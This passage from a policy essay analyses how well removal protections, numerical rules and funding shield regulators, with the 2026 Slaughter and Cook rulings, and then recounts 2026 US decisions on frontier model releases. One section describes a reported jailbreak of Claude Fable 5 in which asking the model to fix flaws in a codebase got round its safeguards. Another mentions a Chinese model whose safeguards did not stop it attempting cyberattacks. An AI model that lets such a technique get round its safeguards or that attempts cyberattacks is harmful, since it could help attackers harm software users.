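The two FDA decisions of 2020 give some reason to think that a numerical rule helps. The agency had expert staff both times, but it had a clear number only for the vaccines, and it openly resisted the president only in that case. Officials could point to a requirement for two months of data, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. But the cases also differed in other ways. Vaccines go to healthy people, who have more to lose from a hidden danger than dying patients do, and the companies supported the rule. The FDA also published the number only after the White House had tried to stop it, so the rule was not public before the dispute began.

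The bank rule met that condition because Congress had written it into law, but it still did not measurably reduce the election effect. One reason may be that capital, unlike the calendar, depends on how officials value a bank's assets, as in the dispute over fair value. A bank with loans valued at $100 million and debts of $97 million has capital of 3 per cent, above the 2 per cent limit. If examiners value the loans at $98.5 million instead, its capital falls to about 1.5 per cent and the FDIC must act. A politician can therefore press for a generous valuation without asking anyone to break the rule.

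Liu and Ngo's comparison is also less conclusive than it looks. Their estimate of how much the 1991 law changed the election effect is so imprecise that, by a rough calculation, the law could have cut the effect by more than half without the study detecting it. There were also different banking crises before and after the law. The evidence, including the AmTrust case, suggests that the rule did not end political delay but may have reduced it.

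Numerical standards and expertise offer little protection from someone with the authority to set them aside. Sebelius could have overruled the FDA on Plan B no matter what number its scientists had used. The president gave the NRC numerical deadlines and told it to revisit the radiation limits its experts relied on. The FCC's open-ended test gave Carr so much freedom that he didn't need to set anything aside. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that it would at least tie decisions to specific technical risks and allow companies to appeal.

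These episodes cannot show how much a published number adds to a regulator's protection from political pressure. They are well known because somebody resisted, resigned or sued, and a regulator who quietly gave way would have left little record. Regulators may also have refused many requests that nobody reported. A better test would compare hundreds of similar decisions before and after an agency adopted a numerical rule, as Liu and Ngo did for banks.

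For AI, what a numerical rule measures would matter as much as having one. A rule that outside testers must have had access to a model for 60 days before its release would resemble the vaccine rule, since anyone could easily check whether it had been met. A rule that a model must score below some level on a test of dangerous skills would be closer to the bank rule, because developers and officials could argue over which test to use, how hard the testers had tried and whether the latest safeguards should count. The test score would be much better evidence of whether the model was safe, but it would also depend on more decisions that political pressure could influence.

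## Appointment, removal and funding of regulators

Even a rule that is hard to dispute needs officials willing to apply it, and they may risk their jobs by doing so. In the United States, the Supreme Court has greatly weakened their main legal protection against dismissal. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving a cause. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day, five justices let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she fights her dismissal. A US body that licensed AI models would probably fall under the *Slaughter* ruling, so Congress would have to protect its decisions mainly by means other than limits on dismissal.

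### What each protection does

| Protection | Purpose | How politicians can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Stop a new president from replacing everyone at once | Dismiss members early, or leave seats empty and fill them together |
| Party balance | Keep some seats out of the president's party | Dismiss the other party's members and don't replace them |
| Required qualifications | Keep out people who don't understand the work | Pick a qualified loyalist, or put an acting official in the post |
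| Removal protection | Let officials make unwelcome decisions without losing their jobs | Find or allege a cause, or abolish the post |
| Fee funding | Stop legislators from using the budget as a threat | Cap the fees, or appoint a head who won't spend the money |
| Quorum rule | Stop one or two members from deciding alone | Leave the body with too few members to act |
| Civil service tenure | Protect expert staff from political dismissal | Reclassify their posts, or cut them |

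Staggered terms limit how quickly a president can replace a regulator's members. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so one seat falls vacant every two years and a president would normally fill two in a four-year term. The NRC has five members with five-year terms, so a new president can appoint a majority in about three years. Resignations let a president fill seats sooner. Cook, for example, first joined the Federal Reserve to finish the last two years of someone else's term. If the president can dismiss members at will, he can remove all the members of either body at once, although the Senate must still confirm their replacements.

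Party balance also depends on removal protection. No more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to one party. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving two Republicans. This did not break the limit because, like the ITC's, it caps each party's seats but does not guarantee the other party any.

Separate funding protects an agency from legislators but not from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress each year, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, announced that the bureau would not take its next instalment. Fees create a further difficulty for AI licensing because, if four developers each paid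 a quarter of a licensing body's budget, officials would know that driving one away would cost the body that quarter.

Tenure for ordinary staff matters because they run the tests and draft decisions. US civil service law generally protects them from arbitrary dismissal, except in posts that involve making or advocating policy. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a 2026 rule applies this exception to tens of thousands more posts, including some at independent agencies. The exception could plausibly also cover a scientist who helped decide how dangerous a model must be before its developer needs a licence.

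The White House can also influence an agency without dismissing anyone. Since 1981, its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has reviewed important rules from ordinary executive agencies before they take effect. In February 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended this review to many independent agencies and barred their staff from adopting legal positions that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempts monetary policy, but not the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. The review would probably not cover an AI regulator's individual licences, but it would cover the rule setting the threshold for granting them, so a president could lower that threshold before any developer applied.

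### Independence in law and in practice

Central banks provide the longest record of how well such protections work. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of 72 countries on 16 features, such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and limits on lending to the government. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Among developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Argentina averaged almost one governor a year between 1950 and 1989, although the legal term was four years. Governors there usually resigned when the government changed.

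Frequent changes of governor are an imperfect sign of political control. A governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may serve for decades, and high inflation may itself lead a government to blame and replace the governor. But the contrast between the two groups of countries suggests that a term set in law protects officials only where politicians expect consequences for ignoring it. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021.

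Legal protections make some difference to how independent regulators are in practice. Hanretty and Koop, in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), compared regulators in many countries and found that those with more formal independence tended to have more actual independence. Part of this relationship may come from political culture, since countries that respect regulators may also write stronger laws.

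A regulator can be more independent in practice than its statute provides. Gorsuch noted that the SEC's statute gives its commissioners no removal protection, yet presidents and courts long behaved as if it did. Such a convention works while everyone follows it, but commissioners have little to rely on in court once a president stops.

Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) estimates the effect of presidential pressure on officials who have legal protection. Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because a president may contact officials for other reasons, such as to discuss a banking crisis, Drechsel concentrated on late 1971, when Nixon was preparing for re-election and White House recordings show him pressing the chairman,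 Arthur Burns, to make borrowing cheaper.

The study uses a structural vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each economic series depends on the past values of all the others. Drechsel included the number of contacts as one of the series and assumed that political pressure explained the surge in 1971. This let him separate the economic effects of pressure from those of other reasons for meeting over the whole period. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raised the price level by more than 8 per cent without increasing output. People also came to expect more inflation than they would after an ordinary cut in interest rates.

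The size of this estimate depends heavily on one unusual episode. Nixon also imposed price controls and ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, and the model may not fully separate the effects of those policies from the effects of his pressure on Burns. The count also misses public pressure, such as presidential posts on social media. But the episode shows fairly clearly that removal protection was not enough. Nixon could not lawfully dismiss Burns over interest rates, and he had less need to because Burns was his former adviser and his own appointee.

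### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years, US law on independent agencies rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, to replace him with someone who supported his policies. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the dismissal unlawful. It described the FTC as a "body of experts" whose work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and allowed Congress to limit dismissals to cases of "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

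Trump did not accuse Slaughter of any of these. He told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and claimed a constitutional power to dismiss her. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *Slaughter*, agreed that he had this power. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president and tells him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that the president needs subordinates to do this and can be responsible for their work only if he can dismiss them. He cited in support the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

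Roberts then found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues them in court. He concluded that *Humphrey's Executor* could protect only an agency that exercises no executive power. The Court overruled anything more that might remain of the precedent.

Roberts also rejected the hope that independence keeps politics out. He wrote that freeing officials from the president does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance" and often just makes them more obedient to Congress. Aquilante's research on trade supports part of this, as it suggests that senators who oversaw the ITC influenced its commissioners' votes. But giving the president more control does not reduce those senators' influence, since they can still approve the agency's budget and question its officials. *Slaughter* may therefore add pressure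 from the president without reducing pressure from Congress.

Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that the president would now control the wide powers independent agencies have to make rules and decide disputes. Congress had given agencies those powers perhaps because it thought the president would not control them, and it would struggle to take them back because a president could veto the attempt. Gorsuch wanted the Court to respond by enforcing stricter limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate. If other justices agree, an AI licensing law with vague criteria could be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one with precise criteria.

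Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves this choice to Congress and the president, who had created dozens of such agencies together. She agreed that officials should answer to voters through the president, but thought that stability and impartial administration mattered too. In her view, the FTC had always been subject to presidential influence. Presidents choose its chair and can use the budget process to affect its policies, and its priorities changed noticeably from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden. Removal protection moderated that influence, and without it the agencies' fixed terms and limits on party membership lose much of their effect.

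Sotomayor listed the NRC among the agencies that the ruling would probably bring under the president's control. Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in 2025. The ITC's commissioners are likely to come under the president's control too, since they apply a statute to private companies.

The majority left several questions open. It did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist tribunals outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. It repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and investigating or providing information for Congress, and suggested that investigating and informing need not involve executive power. It also said nothing about the tenure of civil servants and lower-ranking officials. Sotomayor feared that the majority's reasoning would extend to these officials, since many exercise some executive power too.

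### *Trump v. Cook*

The Federal Reserve was the exception. In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, accused Fed governor Lisa Cook in an online post of describing two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get better mortgage terms. Trump demanded her resignation within 30 minutes of the post and dismissed her five days later. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the Fed's 111 years. Cook denied fraud and said the accusation was a pretext for punishing her independence on interest rates. Her lawyer called one of the two descriptions an isolated mistake that other loan documents contradicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026).

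The law allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause". The government argued that courts could not review what he counted as a cause, that almost any concern about a person's conduct would qualify, and that judges could not keep Cook in office during the lawsuit. Roberts and four colleagues thought the government would probably lose on all three points. They held that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply before her dismissal, and that a social media post calling on her to resign provided neither.

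Roberts did not fully define "cause", but he set what he called a substantial threshold. He said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct was and whether it was connected to the governor's duties. Otherwise, any past mistake could become an excuse for dismissal, and governors would have this in mind whenever they voted. He was concerned about pressure on officials still in office, which dismissal statistics cannot measure.

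The Court's interim ruling decided only that Cook could remain while her case continues. It did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether Trump could eventually remove her, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh emphasised in a separate opinion. He also thought the Court should settle whether the Federal Reserve could keep its protection after *Slaughter*, because even brief uncertainty might cause economic turmoil.

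The majority justified treating the Federal Reserve differently mainly by history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and put private shareholders' representatives in charge of most decisions. Roberts concluded that the founders had accepted a central bank outside the president's control, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, and private regional banks share in its decisions. The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the governors' protection.

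Sotomayor welcomed the result but doubted that the distinction would last. She asked why the danger of political interference should justify independence for monetary policy but not for other work that Congress considered just as sensitive. The majority's answer depends on which institutions existed in the 1790s, so it is little help to a regulator of a newer technology such as AI.

The ruling allowed Trump to try again with a fairer procedure, and he did. On 5 August 2026 a White House aide, Dan Scavino, wrote to Cook that there was a "distinct nexus" between financial trustworthiness and a governor's duties, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026). Roberts had used the word "nexus" for the same test five weeks earlier. In October Trump appointed a committee to investigate. It gave Cook a closed hearing on 5 November, two days after the midterm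 elections, and until 10 November to add a written reply, according to *Trump renews push to oust Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (News, 2026).

Removal protection has therefore given Cook time to contest her removal, stated reasons for it, and a court that can examine those reasons. Slaughter had none of these by the end of her case. The Supreme Court had also refused to reinstate other dismissed agency heads while their cases were pending, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). But Cook has spent more than a year defending herself, which may discourage other governors. So far the pressure has not produced the policy Trump wanted. Kevin Warsh, whom he chose to lead the Federal Reserve, recently raised interest rates, according to Mother Jones' *Trump tries—yet again—to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

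### Where an AI licensing body would stand

No court has considered an AI licensing body, so its legal position must be inferred. It would probably exercise executive power, because it would write binding criteria, apply them to private companies, refuse permission to some, and fine or sue those that released a model without a licence. The FTC does comparable things. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it executes Congress's mandate against private parties.

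Expertise would not change this. The 1935 Court gave weight to the FTC's expert character, but the 2026 majority considered an agency's powers regardless of its members' expertise. A precise technical mandate might strengthen the president's claim, because the more closely officials follow criteria that Congress wrote, the more clearly they are executing a law.

Several legal scholars reject the premise. Caleb Nelson, a law professor who generally interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, argued in *Must Administrative Officers Serve at the President's Pleasure?* (2025) that neither its text nor its early history gives the president an unlimited power of dismissal. Christine Chabot has pointed to the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt and included the chief justice and the vice president, whom the president could not dismiss from those offices. Roberts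 replied that the president could still have removed them from the commission. A future Court may accept these arguments, but they conflict with *Slaughter*, so lower courts cannot adopt them now.

A narrower argument would accept the ruling but treat licensing as adjudication, as US administrative law already does. The majority left open the status of specialist tribunals, and the dissent cites research by Beau Baumann and Jed Shugerman on the long history of independence for "quasi-judicial" officials. If one agency wrote the criteria and prosecuted violations, and a separate tribunal only decided contested applications, Congress might be able to protect the tribunal's members from removal. But Roberts counted the FTC's own adjudication as executive, so a tribunal that heard appeals after a refusal would have a better chance than one that issued the licences.

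Congress might instead protect lower-ranking officials. *United States v. Perkins* (1886) allows some removal protection for officers appointed by a department head, and *Slaughter* did not overrule it. But in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Court required that a senior official be able to review the decisions of patent judges, who were appointed this way. A protected AI examiner could probably refuse a licence without being sacked, but a political appointee could then grant it. Sebelius had this kind of authority over the FDA in the Plan B dispute.

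Giving AI licensing to the Federal Reserve would not solve the problem either. Roberts wrote in a footnote to *Cook* that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, and licensing AI models is very remote from it.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can still require Senate confirmation, scientific qualifications and a limit on seats per party, which would affect whom the president appoints. It can also set fixed terms, although in *Cook* Roberts described a term without removal protection as setting a maximum time in office, not a guaranteed minimum. These rules make replacing a whole commission politically harder, but not unlawful.

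Congress can protect licensing decisions more securely than it can protect the commissioners who make them. It could require the commission to refuse a licence unless the developer proves specified facts, to publish its reasons and test results, and to decide by a deadline. Someone harmed by a decision could ask a court to check it against the evidence. A president could dismiss every commissioner, but their replacements would still have to explain why a model that failed a test had passed it a month later.

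Judicial review would protect developers from political refusals of a licence better than it would protect the public from political approvals. A company refused a licence has an obvious reason to sue, but members of the public who fear a future disaster often cannot, because US courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. Congress has limited power to widen the right to sue.

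An independent testing body may be the strongest option left. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. Congress could create a similar office to test frontier models and publish the results, and leave licensing to an official who answers to the president. The two jobs would have to be kept separate because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The Supreme Court struck down a law on those grounds in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because it gave the head of the audit office the power to decide on spending cuts. Developers might refuse to hand over their models to a tester without enforcement powers, unless another agency can compel them.

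A tester's legal position is not entirely safe. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, among the agencies that *Slaughter* might affect. A body that clearly belongs to Congress would be legally safer than one inside the executive branch, but legislators could then put pressure on it.

Congress could also give the licensing power an expiry date. Gorsuch worried that a president can veto any attempt by Congress to take back power. If a licensing law lapsed after five years, a president who had abused the power would need Congress's agreement to keep it. But AI developers could also block the renewal, which would leave the country with no licensing at all.

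*Slaughter* concerns only federal officials. States can protect their own regulators from governors if their constitutions allow it, as many do. A state that licensed AI models could therefore have a more independent regulator than the federal government could, at least until Congress overrode its law.

### Countries where removal protection is lawful

The European Union requires member states to protect some regulators from dismissal. Its data protection law allows governments to dismiss members of a national privacy authority only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions of the job. Hungary avoided an open dismissal by abolishing its data protection commissioner's office at the end of 2011, more than two years before the commissioner's term was due to end, and creating a new authority with a different head. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke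 EU law. The judgment made abolition riskier for other governments, but it came too late for the commissioner to complete the term.

Central bank governors in the euro area can challenge a dismissal directly in the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authorities barred the governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his post on suspicion of bribery. The EU court annulled the ban the next year because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023. Strong protection can thus keep a dishonest official in office as well as an honest one, which is why US law allows dismissal "for cause".

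Legal protection from dismissal may also go unused. In January 2025 British ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority. The law limits the grounds for dismissing a chairman, but Bokkerink agreed to step down, so ministers never had to prove any. They replaced him on an interim basis with a former head of Amazon's British business.

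The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission. EU law would allow an independent agency for frontier AI whose leaders are protected from removal, but the EU has not created one. The AI Office's staff have civil service tenure, but commissioners who also negotiate trade deals and promote European industry make the final decisions.

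## How the US government decided on frontier model releases in 2026

The United States has no AI licensing body, but in June 2026 its government twice decided who could use new frontier models. First, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to cut off foreign users of its two most capable models, and the company withdrew both worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials published no standard for either decision, and the government's own testing unit, CAISI, had no power to make them.

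### A testing unit that could not block a release

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since. CAISI tests models and helps develop standards, but developers take part voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model that does badly in its tests. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

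CAISI had no veto, so it could affect a release mainly by publishing its findings. It had reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and Republican senator Ted Budd credited its work in a letter with helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Published results also make it harder for officials to restrict a safe model or ignore a dangerous one. During 2026 CAISI lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

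Collin Burns, an AI researcher, ran CAISI for four days in April. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. His former job might have been a good reason for him to stand aside from tests of Anthropic's models, but it was a weaker reason to remove him as director. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its technology.

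His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent leader in early November.

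On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. In the 26 June letter, Budd asked Cairncross to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

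The halt was partial. In July, NIST's website carried a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and the British AI Security Institute. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cited the assessment in an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He complained, among other things, that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan had called for such work. By November, the Associated Press reported, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

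The White House has also brought CAISI closer to its own staff. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce made the change necessary. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry, while others think CAISI could gain influence and perhaps money. CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

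Commerce publicly confirmed Fall's resignation and Raman's acting role. The accounts of the order to stop publishing, the new reporting lines and the reason for Burns's removal all come from unnamed sources. If those accounts are right, politicians put pressure on CAISI through appointment, removal and control of publication within a few months. They could do this without breaking any protection, because CAISI's director had no fixed term and CAISI had no legal duty to publish.

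### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). His advisers had disagreed about how far to go. Just Security noted that Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". The White House planned to sign an earlier draft in May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had stopped the signing. Opponents feared that the review would slow American developers in their race with China, or become a licensing system. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's early-access period from 90 days to 30.

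The order describes a voluntary process. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified benchmarks of the model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The process does not let officials refuse permission for a public release.

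The Treasury, the War Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to set this up. They had to consult Commerce, through NIST, but Commerce was not in charge. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a significant choice to give an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI. The NSA has far more expertise in cyberattacks than most agencies, but it also gathers intelligence, so it may want to use a model's hacking abilities as well as contain them. This conflict is much like the one over the flawed encryption standard. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

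The order's section on frontier models also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority anyway.

This disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. Companies also cannot enforce any part of the order in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that officials could come to expect the voluntary steps. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce restricted two models under a different power.

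### The export controls on Anthropic

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first it shared the model only with selected organisations. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that block dangerous requests. A few days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

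The letter told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the advocacy group's lawsuit for government records, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

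Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it was most likely using rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Those rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let Commerce send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

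It is unclear whether the law reaches this far. A model's weights are the easiest part to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude. Commerce might instead argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted that existing law covered it.

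Sacks, giving the government's account, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to Sacks, the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon," and the controls were a last resort.

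Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. By its account, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. The government had supplied only verbal evidence.

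Both sides could be right about what the demonstration showed and still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Because Fable shares the abilities of Mythos, a jailbreak that exposes only trivial flaws in one test might expose serious ones elsewhere. An independent tester could have addressed the important question of how widely the technique worked by trying it on many kinds of task, then published the results without explaining how to repeat it. CAISI had the relevant expertise, but Commerce published no such test.

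The government then relaxed the controls in stages. It first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of trusted partners, without disclosing who they were or how it had chosen them, according to Protect Democracy. On 30 June, 18 days after its letter, Commerce lifted all the controls, and public access resumed on 1 July. Fable returned with stricter safeguards that more often passed requests to a weaker model. Londoño noted that the change followed private talks, and that nobody outside them knew what would make a model safe enough. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process that is "grounded in technical facts".

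### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. After it showed the government the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government, and it agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

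On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government identified no law that had required OpenAI to wait and published no test that the model had passed in the meantime. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire the necessary experts, according to PYMNTS.

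OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but Anthropic's models were still off the market that day, and Sacks had blamed the export controls on Anthropic's refusal to act. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, argues that those controls now serve as an implicit threat to every developer. No document shows that officials threatened OpenAI, but they may not have needed to, since any company in its position could see that refusing might lead to similar controls.

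### The unpublished framework

The three departments finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, the deadline in Trump's order. Two days later a White House official confirmed that it was complete but would not describe it. The framework was not classified, but the official told reporters that this did not oblige the White House to share it widely, according to Protect Democracy.

That week White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that weren't invited did not learn what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent. A developer that knows the rules can design its tests and schedule around them, so the secrecy could help large companies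 even if officials treat every application alike.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy had already requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages of records but blacked out almost everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026). In early November, the national cyber director's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

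There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. Detailed benchmarks could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train a model to do well on the tests without making it safer. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the legal authority and the way officials choose trusted partners, not for the benchmarks or the threshold. Disclosing the legal authority seems unlikely to help an attacker.

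That autumn, leading developers entered another voluntary arrangement with the White House, agreeing to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking into other systems. In early October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members also include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

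In early December, members of the force met six of the companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord concerns how companies check themselves and does not settle when the government may delay or withdraw a model.

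### Who decided, and on what grounds

The government's main decisions between June and August had little in common except that outsiders could not check them.

| Decision | Who decided | Legal power | Published criterion | Evidence released | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Commerce Department | Probably export control law | None | No test results; Sacks described the jailbreak publicly | No public process; Anthropic negotiated privately |
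| Let chosen partners use Mythos 5 again (late June) | Unnamed government agencies | Probably the same | None | None; the partners' names are secret | None known |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to a small group (26 June) | OpenAI, at the government's request | None stated | None | No test results | None; OpenAI could have refused |
| Lift the controls on Anthropic (30 June) | Commerce Department | Probably export control law | None | No test results | None known for anyone who thought the models unsafe |
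| Clear GPT-5.6 for broad release (reported 8 July) | Trump administration | None stated | None | No test results | None known for anyone who thought the model unsafe |
| Adopt the review framework (1 August) | Treasury, War and Homeland Security, in consultation with the White House | Executive Order 14409; no statute stated | None; the benchmarks are classified | 132 pages, almost entirely redacted | The order creates no enforceable rights |

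The lack of an appeal affects the public as well as developers. Anthropic could at least negotiate, but a hospital worried that Fable would help attackers had no way to challenge the model's return. A business that relied on Fable could not challenge its withdrawal either, and had no published reasons to help it judge whether the model might be withdrawn again.

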